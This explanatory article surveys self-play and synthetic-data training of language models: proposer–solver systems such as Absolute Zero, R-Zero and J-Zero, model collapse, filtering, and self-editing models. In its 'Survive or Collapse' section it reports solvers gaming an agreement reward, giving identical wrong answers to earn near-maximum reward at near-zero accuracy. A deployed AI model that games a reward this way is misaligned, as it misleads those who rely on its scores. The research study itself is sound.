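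These are small experiments with wide margins of error. The 95 percent interval for GRPO with early stopping runs from 0 to 28.1 percent, and the only evidence from outside the Qwen family is one run of a 4-billion-weight Gemma model, which peaked at 32.8 percent and ended at zero. R1-Zero kept improving over a run 50 times as long as Lin's longest, and the model was almost 100 times larger. Its training also used different problems and far more attempts per update than small experiments usually can, so the comparison shows that collapse can be avoided but doesn't identify which difference prevents it.

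## Models that set their own problems

As a model improves, it learns less from a fixed set of problems like the one DeepSeek used for R1. If the model wrote its own problems, it could keep them at the right difficulty, much as AlphaGo Zero always faced an opponent of its own strength. But the rules of Go determine who won, whereas a problem the model invents comes without an answer key and may have no answer.

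### The proposer and the solver

These systems train two roles. A proposer sets problems and a solver answers them. The two can be one model with two different prompts, or two copies of the same base model. A typical round goes like this:

1. The proposer writes a batch of problems, in some systems with earlier ones in view and an instruction to write something different.
2. A filter discards problems that are malformed or, if the system can tell, have no definite answer.
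3. The solver makes several attempts at each remaining problem.
4. Running code, a vote or a judge gives each attempt a verdict.
5. The solver earns a reward for each accepted attempt, and the proposer earns one that depends on how many attempts succeeded.
6. Training updates both roles, usually with GRPO or a similar algorithm.

Some systems update the proposer and solver together, and others alternate between them. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the proposer gets five updates and then the solver gets ten. The solver's accuracy on its training questions drops sharply with each new set because the new questions are harder.

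The solver learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, so the useful problems are those it solves some of the time. A proposer rewarded when the solver succeeded would pose trivial problems such as 1 + 1, and one rewarded only when the solver failed would pose problems nobody can answer. The solver's results on a problem vary most when its pass rate, $p$, is 0.5.

The two best-known systems turn this into different formulas. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, give the proposer

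$$r=\begin{cases}0&\text{if } p=0 \text{ or } p=1\\1-p&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

while Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use

$$r=1-2\,\big|\,p-\tfrac12\,\big|$$

| Solver's pass rate | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute Zero's proposer earns | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| R-Zero's proposer earns | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's formula rarely rewards very hard problems, even though $1-p$ is close to 1 for them. The system estimates $p$ from a few attempts, and if the solver fails all of them, as it usually does on a very hard problem, the problem earns nothing. With $n$ attempts, the expected reward for a problem with true pass rate $p$ is $(1-p)-(1-p)^n$. For eight attempts, this peaks at a pass rate of about 0.26. A problem that the solver gets right once in a hundred tries earns only 0.07 on average.

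In R-Zero, $p$ is the share of the solver's ten attempts that give the most common answer, so it can't be below 0.1. It isn't really a pass rate, because there is no reference answer to check the attempts against. A question on which five of the ten attempts give the same wrong answer earns the full reward. A badly worded question can also earn it if the attempts split between two interpretations.

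### Absolute Zero

Absolute Zero trains one model in both roles on small Python problems. Each problem has a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program adds up the digits of a number, the input is 47 and the output is 11. The solver can face three kinds of problem:

- In deduction, it sees the program and the input and has to predict the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input. Here 29 is as good as 47, so the system runs the program on the solver's input and compares the result with 11.
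- In induction, it sees half of a set of input–output pairs with a short description, and has to write the program. The program must also get the hidden pairs right, so a list of memorised cases would fail.

For the first two kinds, the proposer writes only the program and the input, and Python computes the output, so the proposer doesn't need to know the answer to its own problem. A problem enters the pool only if its program runs without an error, returns something, uses no packages from a list of risky ones, and produces the same output when run twice. For induction, the proposer takes a program from the pool and writes new inputs and a description for it.

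Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three programming tests and six mathematics tests. The table gives average scores in percent for models with 7 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General base model | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| The same after Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Alibaba's instruction-trained version | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
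| Coding model | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same after Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (57,000 curated mathematics problems) | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

The coding model scored 50.4 overall, the highest in the comparison by 1.8 points. Some models trained on curated problems scored higher in mathematics.

The gains in mathematics are surprising because the model practised only on code. Zhao and colleagues report that six models trained on curated programming problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics, against 10.9 and 15.2 for theirs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because four of the six started from the instruction-trained version, which already scored 37.0 and so had much less to gain. After training on its own problems, the general base model scored almost the same as that instruction-trained version, and some of its gain probably came from learning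 to write out a usable answer. But it reached that score without any human questions or answers after pretraining, and the coding model scored higher.

The gains depended heavily on the starting model. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on curated problems. It also occasionally wrote reasoning that Zhao and colleagues flagged as a safety concern.

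### R-Zero and its labels

R-Zero drops the code executor, so it can use mathematics problems written in ordinary language. It takes two copies of a base model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn. Once the proposer has been updated, it writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the question's label. A question enters the training set only if three to seven of the ten answers match its label, and the solver then trains on these labels as if they were correct.

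The filter removes questions on which the solver's answers vary widely, since these questions are often ambiguous. Without the filter, the 4-billion-weight model's average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7 percent. But the filter also removes every question with eight or more matching answers, and the vote is most likely to be right on those questions.

Huang and colleagues report average scores on seven mathematics tests after each round, in percent:

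| Weights of the Qwen3 base model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the gain comes in the first round, and every model eventually gets worse, with the largest declining last. With an 8-billion-weight model, about two-thirds of the gain came without training the proposer. Questions from an untrained proposer raised the average from 48.6 to 52.1 percent, and questions from a trained one raised it to 53.7.

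Worsening labels are a likely cause of the decline, and *Literature Review*, a blog summary of the work, gives this explanation. The proposer is designed to find questions near the limit of the solver's ability. As it gets better at this, the solver's most common answer, which serves as the label, is wrong more often, so the solver trains on more mistakes.

*Tempo-Zero* (2026), a self-play system for questions about videos, shows how unreliable such labels can be. It gets its answers by running programs, so they can be compared with the labels a vote would have produced. A vote over eight attempts would have given the wrong label for 56.8 percent of the questions with a 4-billion-weight model and 48.2 percent with an 8-billion one. Keeping only questions with unanimous answers wouldn't have solved the problem, because all eight of the smaller model's attempts agreed on a wrong answer in 21.3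 percent of cases. Wrong attempts coincide more easily on multiple-choice questions like these than in open-ended mathematics, so R-Zero's error rate may well be lower.

### Problems from documents and software

A proposer can also draw on information from outside the model. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a model to answer questions with a search engine. The proposer writes questions that need different numbers of linked facts. For example, if a question names only a film and asks where its director was born, the solver has to find the director and then the birthplace. As the solver improves, simple questions earn the proposer less reward, which pushes it towards questions that need more linked facts. Both roles start from the same base model and train without human-written questions or answers.

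SPICE does something similar with text. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) describes it as a model that writes questions from retrieved passages and trains on them. If the solver can't see the passage, the proposer has information the solver lacks, whereas in R-Zero both work from the same memory. According to *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), Self-play SWE-RL applies the code-running approach to software engineering.

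Outside material can add new facts to the loop, which R-Zero's votes and Absolute Zero's small programs cannot. But the answer to a question about a passage can be wrong if the passage is wrong or the proposer misreads it. Checking answers by running code avoids these errors, although it works for a narrower range of problems.

### Survive or collapse

Absolute Zero runs code to check the solver's answers and to decide which problems enter the pool, while R-Zero does neither. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two uses of code to find out which one keeps training stable.

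Qwen3-4B-Base served as both proposer and solver on one of Absolute Zero's tasks, predicting the output of a Python function. The solver's reward came either from the true output or from agreement, the share of its sixteen attempts that gave the same answer. The proposer's reward was $1-p$, where $p$ was the share of eight fresh attempts that matched either the true output or the output the proposer had given. The filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, anything the system could parse went into the pool.

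They repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language with fifteen operators, where every valid expression gives exactly one whole number. This rules out ambiguous outputs and anything the model might remember about Python from pretraining. The scores are accuracies on held-out problems, which started at about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language:

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Python | Small language |
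| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, all runs that used the filter learned, while those without it ended with scores below 0.01. The choice of reward made little difference. Using true outputs for both roles, the most resource-intensive option, raised the score by only 0.04 compared with using them for neither.

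Without the filter, the runs failed in two ways. In one, where agreement earned the reward, the solver learned to give the same answer in every attempt, whether or not it was right. Within about 200 updates, its reward was close to the maximum, but its true accuracy was close to zero. The collapse that He and colleagues saw with votes therefore also happened in the small language.

Solvers rewarded using true outputs failed for another reason. The proposer began to write programs whose output depends on side effects, how Python displays decimals, or an internal order that changes from run to run. The "true" output was then partly accidental, so the solver could learn nothing from it. In the small language, which has no such programs, these solvers stayed close to their starting accuracy.

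Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter is enough for stability under every reward they tried, and that no reward is enough without it. The second claim is well supported for Python, but the first is supported only for runs of up to 700 updates. That may be too few to see a collapse. In He and colleagues' experiments, the most stable training on votes collapsed only after about 1,000 updates, even though the problems were properly posed. The successful runs that rewarded agreement also relied on an outside check, because the filter runs each program to determine what the solver practises on.

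### When a better-informed proposer makes things worse

With the filter off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the Python run unexpectedly collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used true outputs than when it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox.

They attribute this to the problems each proposer writes. A proposer checked against the real output concentrates on clean, well-defined programs, where the solver's attempts can quickly settle on one answer. If the solver is rewarded for agreement, that answer doesn't have to be right, so clean problems lead to meaningless agreement sooner than messy ones. The real output affects which problems the proposer writes, but it isn't used to judge the solver's answers.

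The reward formula doesn't slow this down either. Once all the attempts agree on a wrong output, the true pass rate is zero and the proposer gets the maximum reward, $1-0=1$. Absolute Zero's formula would give it a reward of 0 in that case.

The effect may not be general. In Python it concerns speed, since both runs ended near zero. In the small language, the run with the better-informed proposer finished at 0.38 and the other at 0.18, the opposite of what the paradox would suggest. With the filter on, the same proposer and solver reached 0.67.

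### A leaky filter and a shortage of problems

Real filters let some bad problems through, so Pu and colleagues also varied the share of failing programs that the filter admitted. They based the solver's reward on agreement and the proposer's reward on the proposer's own claims. When the filter admitted 5 percent of failing programs, held-out accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. As the share rose from 20 to 40 percent, held-out accuracy fell from 0.651 to 0.004. The average score on a broader mix of tests was still slightly above its starting level at 40 percent, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

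Another run started with a strict filter, which was loosened after 150 updates to let in 5 percent of failing programs. By update 500 its accuracy was 0.48, compared with 0.69 under the strict filter throughout. Oddly, this did more harm than letting in 5 percent from the start, though the difference may partly reflect variation between runs.

With a strict filter, the solver stopped improving after about 440 updates. It learned quickly for about the first 160, then more slowly from old problems. Late in training, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's problems qualified for the pool. Loosening the filter didn't help, because too few new problems were at a useful difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

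### The same problem in different words

R-Zero has a similar shortage, but it is easy to miss because the questions look varied. For example, one question could be about a farm with chickens and rabbits that have 10 heads and 28 legs between them, and another about a car park with 10 motorbikes and cars that have 28 wheels. The questions share few words, but both require solving $x+y=10$ and $2x+4y=28$, so someone who can solve one learns little from the other.

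R-Zero's proposer loses reward for questions that share wording with others in the same batch. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that this penalty fell during training while repetition rose. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each new question was equivalent to any of the three most similar questions from earlier rounds, and the share of duplicates rose from 71 to 84 percent. The proposer had learned to vary the wording, and it could reuse old questions without losing reward because the penalty applied only within the current batch.

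R-Diverse compares solution methods instead. A separate coding model turns each question into a short program with neutral variable names, so the farm and car park questions would produce nearly identical programs. Another model converts the program into a vector, and the proposer loses reward when that vector is close to others from the same batch or earlier rounds. The solver also revisits some old questions.

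With these changes, the 4-billion-weight model scored 50.7 percent on the mathematics tests after three rounds and 52.6 after five. In Li and colleagues' run of R-Zero, the score fell from 49.1 after round three to 42.9 after round five, almost back to where it started. Removing the penalty for repeating earlier rounds lowered R-Diverse's score by 3.0 points, more than any other change they tested. The problems also got harder. The untrained base model solved 47.5 percent of the questions from round one and 39 percent of those from round five, measured against GPT-4o's answers. Repetition therefore contributes to R-Zero's decline, though GPT-4o still judged about half of R-Diverse's questions to be duplicates.

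Mishra's simpler system, Prism, sorts mathematics into 128 regions and rewards the proposer more for questions in regions it has rarely covered. Prism also starts each new proposer from the latest solver, because a proposer repeatedly trained from its own earlier versions tends to produce a narrower range of questions. Prism beat R-Zero by about 4 points on the AMC.

### J-Zero's ten rounds

Chu and colleagues claim a much longer run. In their tests, R-Zero and a related system called G-Zero peaked after two rounds, while J-Zero improved through all ten. (R-Zero's 4-billion-weight model lasted three rounds in the other two studies, so the exact peak depends on the set-up.)

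J-Zero adds a third role, a judge that scores the solver's answers from 0 to 1. The judge allows training on open-ended tasks, such as writing a resignation email. The proposer gets a higher reward when the average score is low, and the solver trains on the tasks where its scores vary most. J-Zero also trains the judge, because a fixed judge would eventually stop distinguishing the solver's better answers from its worse ones.

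The method ranks answers by how they were produced rather than by the judge's assessment. It assumes that the solver's answer is better than the proposer's, because only the solver trains on answering, and that an answer assembled from solved subtasks is better than one the solver produces in a single attempt. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 check these assumptions. The first held in 87.9 percent of comparisons at the start and in about 66 percent later. The second held in only 21.1 percent in round one and didn't pass half until round four, before reaching 70 to 80 percent. The judge trains on equal numbers of both kinds of comparison, so in round one its training labels agreed with Claude's only about 55 percent of the time.

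Over ten rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 44.9 to 54.4 percent on tests with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. When the judge was frozen, the model reached 52.7 and 16.4. Training the judge therefore accounted for less than a fifth of the first gain and about two-fifths of the second, though it seems to explain why the gains continued.

There are several reasons for caution:

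- Ten rounds are not many updates. The solver gets 15 per round, so the whole run has 150.
- The largest solver has 8 billion weights, and the analysis of all ten rounds uses the 4-billion one. On a Llama model that already followed instructions, the gains were 1.9 points on checkable tests and 0.4 on open-ended ones.
- The judge was a ready-made 8-billion-weight reward model. R-Zero had no such help, so the comparison isn't only between training methods.
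- Other models graded the open-ended tests. A solver trained to please one model may partly have learned what models like.
- The test scores decided when to stop. Each run ended when either average began to fall, and the last version before the fall counted as the result. This flatters every method slightly and can also end a run that would have recovered, as R-Zero's 1.7-billion-weight model partly did in round four.

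J-Zero is good evidence that the two-round plateau isn't inevitable. It is weaker evidence that a model can improve itself from nothing, because part of what the solver learned was already in the judge it was given.

### What "zero data" leaves out

The names of these systems suggest that people supply no data, which usually means that training after pretraining uses no problems or answers written by people. This is very nearly true of Absolute Zero. People gave it one example, a function that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it. Pu and colleagues started their Python runs with 32 problems.

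Even then, a good deal comes from outside the loop:

| System | What gives the solver its verdict | Other help from outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute Zero | Python | One example program, rules for valid programs |
| R-Zero | A vote | Limits on difficulty, a penalty for repeated wording |
| R-Diverse | A vote | A coding model and a model that compares programs |
| Prism | A vote | A map of topics made from about 12,500 existing problems |
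| J-Zero | A judge trained beforehand | Example requests and a list of task types |

Mishra acknowledges that Prism is not strictly data-free. J-Zero's instructions to the proposer limit mathematics, reasoning and logic to no more than about one request in six, so people set the curriculum's balance before the first round. Dr. Zero's outside help includes everything the search engine can find.

All of the systems also start from a base model trained on human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with no human data. People write the prompts and reward formulas, choose the tests, and decide when to stop. The stopping decision matters because results get worse if the loop runs too long.

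Some researchers deliberately use a little human data. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* gives its proposer a few human-labelled examples. According to Mishra, this delays the plateau but also shifts the questions towards the topics that people chose.

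## Synthetic data and training across model generations

The solver in a self-play loop trains on problems that a copy of itself wrote. Developers also pass model-written text from one model to another, including from a current model to its replacement. Researchers call all such text synthetic data, but most of the ways of using it can't keep improving the best model.

### Teachers, rewriters and successors

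In distillation, a stronger model writes the training text for a weaker one. In 2025, for example, DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on solutions that its R1 model had written. The weaker model can improve a lot because the stronger one has already found the solutions. But a model that copies a stronger one perfectly only matches it, so distillation mostly transfers ability to weaker models.

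A model can also rewrite human text. It might turn an encyclopedia article into a summary, questions with answers, or a list of the article's implications. The facts still come from the article's author, but a model may learn them better from several wordings than from one. Models can also be used to select human text, which produces no synthetic text. Craw4LLM (Yang et al., 2025) is a web crawler that uses a learned scorer to decide which pages to fetch. It reached over 95 percent of the performance of an ideal selection while fetching 21 percent of the pages.

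Finally, a model can write training data for its own successor. In one documented case, R1 was first trained on an edited version of R1-Zero's reasoning. Only this practice could keep improving models over many generations, because distillation needs an existing better model and rewriting needs human text. It is also the most vulnerable to model collapse.

### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which each generation's output pollutes the training data of the next. Early on, the models lose the rare parts of the original distribution. Later, they produce a narrow range of outputs that hardly resembles the original.

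A normal distribution is enough to show the effect. Draw $n$ samples from one with variance $\sigma^2$, and fit a new normal distribution to them by taking their mean $\bar x$ and their variance

$$s^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2$$

Then draw $n$ new samples from the fitted distribution, fit again, and repeat. The sample mean lies closer to its own samples than the true mean does, so $s^2$ comes out slightly too small on average:

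$$\mathbb E[s^2]=\sigma^2-\frac{\sigma^2}{n}=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\sigma^2$$

The next generation treats $s^2$ as the true variance, so after $k$ rounds the expected variance is $(1-1/n)^k\sigma^2$. After 100 rounds, this is about 37 percent of $\sigma^2$ for $n=100$ and about 90 percent for $n=1{,}000$.

A chain of models usually ends with a variance below this average, because a few chains drift to a large variance by chance and raise it. About half of the chains with $n=100$ end below 13 percent. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance in this example tends to zero while the mean settles at some constant.

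Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the bias, and Shumailov and colleagues use that version in their theorem. The expected variance then stays the same in every round, but the variance still goes to zero with probability 1 because the random errors multiply. For example, a factor that is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5 averages 1, but multiplying by one of each gives 0.75.

Models can also lose rare words. If a word makes up one in every thousand words of a language, 37 percent of 1,000-word samples won't contain it. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in such a sample will never write the word, and neither will successors trained on its output. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports an argument that languages with little text online may suffer earlier and more severely for this reason.

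Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m, on the wikitext2 dataset. They fine-tuned it on the real text, had it continue every block of 64 tokens, and trained the next generation on the continuations. The model trained on real text had a perplexity of 34 when tested on real text, which means its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. Later generations trained only on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, the loss in performance was minor.

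Generating the training text with beam search may have made the collapse worse. Beam search looks for a likely continuation instead of drawing one at random, so unusual phrases were already missing from the text before the next model trained on it.

### Keeping the old data

In these examples, synthetic data replaces most or all of the real data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that text on the web accumulates, and that developers usually train each model on more data than the last. They show that keeping the real data and adding synthetic data to it can stop the error from growing without limit.

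A simpler version of the normal example shows why. Suppose every model knows the variance and has to estimate only the mean. The first estimate, from $n$ real samples, has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. If new samples replace the old ones, every round adds another independent error of that size. If they join the old ones, the batch from round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the pool. Its random error moves the estimate by $1/i$ as much, and therefore adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The total is

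$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots\Big)<1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first estimate's:

| Use of the new samples | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the old ones, $n$ each round | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| Replace the old ones, $n$ more each round | 2.93 | 5.19 | No limit, but slow growth |
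| Join all the earlier ones | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe the same pattern for linear regression. The middle row matters because accumulation also gives later models more data. More data alone slows the damage, but the damage has a limit only if the original data stays in the pool.

One experiment trained language models with between 9 and 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each generation started from random weights. When newly generated stories replaced the old ones, the error on held-out stories rose from one generation to the next. When they were added to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was itself synthetic. It protected the later models because it came from stronger models outside the loop.

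The results for images were less reassuring. Even with accumulated data, a model that generated human faces slowly got worse and stopped producing details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which a different image model, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated.

Some researchers dispute that mixing solves the problem. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), however, cites Schaeffer and colleagues' view that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions. The disagreement is partly about what "collapse" means. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for error that grows without limit. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues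 (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, use it for any model that does worse than the one that generated its training data. By that definition, even the bottom row of the table is a collapse, because its error of 1.64 is worse than the first model's 1. In this example, accumulating data keeps the error from growing without limit but never produces a better model.

### Choosing what to keep

Everything so far applies to models trained on the previous model's unfiltered output. Filtering changes the result because it can select answers that are better than the ones the model usually gives.

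Feng and colleagues trained a small network on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) of 5 × 5 matrices. Its first-choice answer was within 1 percent of the truth for 20.2 percent of the matrices. When it generated 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate for 60.4 percent of the matrices. But the network could not recognise the accurate candidates. The one it found most probable was within 1 percent of the truth for 19.2 percent of the matrices, no better than its first-choice answer.

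New networks trained from scratch on up to 10 million unfiltered synthetic answers did worse than the network that generated the answers, even with 50 times as much data. When a filter kept only answers within 1 percent of the correct value, accuracy nearly doubled.

Filters don't have to be perfect. Suppose each question has two possible answers, a share $e$ of the synthetic answers is wrong, and the filter keeps right answers with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data if $(1-e)\,t>e\,f$, or

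$$e<\frac{t}{t+f}$$

Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a simple classifier is always right below this threshold and always wrong above it. With no filter, the threshold is one half. If the filter keeps 80 percent of the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones, the threshold rises to two-thirds, so a model that is wrong 60 percent of the time could still train a good successor. Results in real training are much less clear-cut, but the ratio $t/(t+f)$ predicted them well. In the eigenvalue task, the new network overtook the old one once this ratio passed about 0.65. A filter that kept every right answer could therefore let through roughly half of the wrong ones.

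A stronger model doesn't always select better training data. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries and compared ways of selecting among them. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but using it to select training data worked no better than selecting at random. Selecting with Llama-2 itself worked better than random selection and produced a model that beat the original. Feng and colleagues attribute this gain to the larger pool of news articles, many of which the original model had not trained on, so the new information was in the articles and not in the summaries. The best filter compared each summary with a professionally written one. Training on only the top eighth of the synthetic summaries, as ranked by this filter, produced a better model than training on all the human summaries, but the filter needed a human summary for every article.

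### The limit set by the filter

Feng and colleagues studied one round of training. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens when a model repeatedly generates data, filters it and retrains on what remains. They use "verifier" for any filter, including a person or a stronger model, and a verifier can make mistakes.

Their theory concerns linear regression, where a model has to estimate a set of true coefficients $\theta^\star$. The filter has its own idea of the coefficients, $\theta_c$, and accepts a data point if it is close enough to what $\theta_c$ predicts. It never reveals $\theta_c$, only a yes or no for each point. Yi and colleagues prove that with suitable synthetic samples the estimate $\theta_k$ after $k$ rounds satisfies

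$$\mathbb E\lVert\theta_k-\theta_c\rVert^2\;\le\;\rho^{2k}\,\mathbb E\lVert\theta_0-\theta_c\rVert^2+\text{sampling noise}$$

for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The noise disappears if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. The model therefore ends up at $\theta_c$, whether or not $\theta_c$ is right.

Suppose the true value of a single coefficient is 10, the filter's value is 11, and the model starts at 7. If $\rho=0.8$ and noise is negligible, each round closes a fifth of the distance to 11. The model moves to 7.8, 8.4 and 9.0, and reaches 9.95 after six rounds. Then it passes 10 and gets worse, approaching 11. The final error of 1 is smaller than the initial error of 3, but a model that started at 9.5 would go from an error of 0.5 to an error of 1.

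This is another way training can improve a model and then harm it, besides the collapse caused by rewarding a model's own confidence. In this theory, a stricter filter speeds up the process but doesn't change where it ends. *Spend Wisely* (2025) also found that models trained on a constant number of reward-filtered samples per round improved at first and then declined. Increasing the number each round usually gave steadier gains.

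Yi and colleagues tested their prediction on handwritten digits. Their image generator started with 500 real images, and a second network, trained to tell real digits from synthetic ones, filtered its output, keeping the most realistic 10 percent. After 40 rounds, the generator's best score on a measure of distance from real images was 21.17, where lower is better. A generator trained directly on 60,000 real images scored 17.56. The strongest filter had also trained on those 60,000 images, so it passed on information that the generator had never seen. With filters trained on fewer images, the gains stopped early or reversed.

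The theory fits a judge better than it fits a proof checker. Yi and colleagues' filter already contains an answer, $\theta_c$, which the model slowly copies. A proof checker contains no proofs but can verify a correct proof of a theorem that nobody has proved, so it doesn't limit the model to known proofs. The model still has to find a new proof before the checker can accept it. Yi and colleagues also point out that language may have no single true model for training to converge to.

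### A model that learns to write its own training data

The methods above choose among texts after a model has written them. SEAL, the method introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), instead trains a model to write useful training text by rewarding it according to how much the text helps it learn.

Their main experiment used passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The model can answer questions about a passage while it has the passage in front of it, but the aim was for it to answer them later from memory. Training works as follows:

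1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. Zweiger and colleagues call this text a self-edit.
2. A copy of the model fine-tunes on the self-edit, using a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights.
3. The updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and a program compares its answers with reference answers.
4. After five self-edits per passage, the model trains on the one that helped most, so it becomes more likely to write self-edits of that kind.

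They ran two rounds of this with 50 passages each, using Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly from memory on new passages, first when the model learned one passage at a time and then when it learned 200 together:

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
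| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone did almost nothing. With one passage, SEAL scored 13.5 points higher than that. Training on implications written by the untrained model accounts for 6.2 of those points, and learning to write better ones accounts for the other 7.3. This is good evidence that rewriting human text can help. With 200 passages, learning to write better implications added only 2.8 points. SEAL slightly outperformed GPT-4.1, which is impressive for a much smaller model, although GPT-4.1 had no training for this task.

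Zweiger and colleagues also let a model with 1 billion weights choose how to train itself on visual puzzles from ARC. It chose from a list of ways to vary the examples, and it set the learning rate and the number of passes through them. Its choices led to correct answers 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent before it learned to choose. But the test used only eight puzzles, all selected because the model could solve them with good training choices, and it solved all eight when people made those choices.

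SEAL has several practical problems. As the model learned one passage after another, its performance on earlier passages gradually declined. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, matters for any system meant to keep learning. Testing each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires fine-tuning and testing a whole model. Gains shrank quickly after the second round. The reward also depends on reference questions and answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it can still see the passage, which would remove this requirement but make the reward less reliable.

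A successor from January 2026, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, uses the newer Qwen3-8B and defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system plans to change itself. This definition could include rewriting the software around the model, but in practice the model still writes only training data and settings, and a fixed procedure carries out the update.

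### The objection that nothing new can come out

A common objection to all of this is that a model can't learn from its own output, because the output contains only what the model already knew. The mathematical version is the data processing inequality. Let $W$ be some fact about the world, $X$ the data a model has learned from, and $Y$ anything it produces from $X$ alone. Then

$$I(Y;W)\le I(X;W)$$

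where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If a model's training data says nothing about who won an election, then no amount of writing about the election will tell it. Synthetic text usually loses some information about the world as well, which is why rare words vanish in model collapse.

But the inequality describes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer can work out from the number 8,051 alone that it equals 83 × 97, so being told the factors adds no information. The factors are new information to a person or a model with limited time. A model can also make such examples with little computation by choosing two primes, multiplying them, and presenting the product as a factoring problem with a known answer.

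Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this distinction into a measure. For a dataset $X$ and a limit $T$ on computation, they look for the model that minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

among models $P$ that stay within the limit. The first term is the length of a description of the model, and the second is the length of the data once the model has helped to compress it. They call the first term, for the best model, epiplexity. It measures the structure that a limited observer can learn, while the second term measures what still looks random to that observer.

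They tested the idea on simple programs that update a row of black and white cells according to a fixed rule. Language models had to predict how a row of 64 cells would look after 48 steps. Under one rule, the pattern was so regular that the models learned it almost at once. Under another, the result looked random and the models learned nothing. Under a third, they kept improving as they trained and learned much more structure. All three programs are tiny and add no information in the classical sense, yet only the third produced data with much to learn from.

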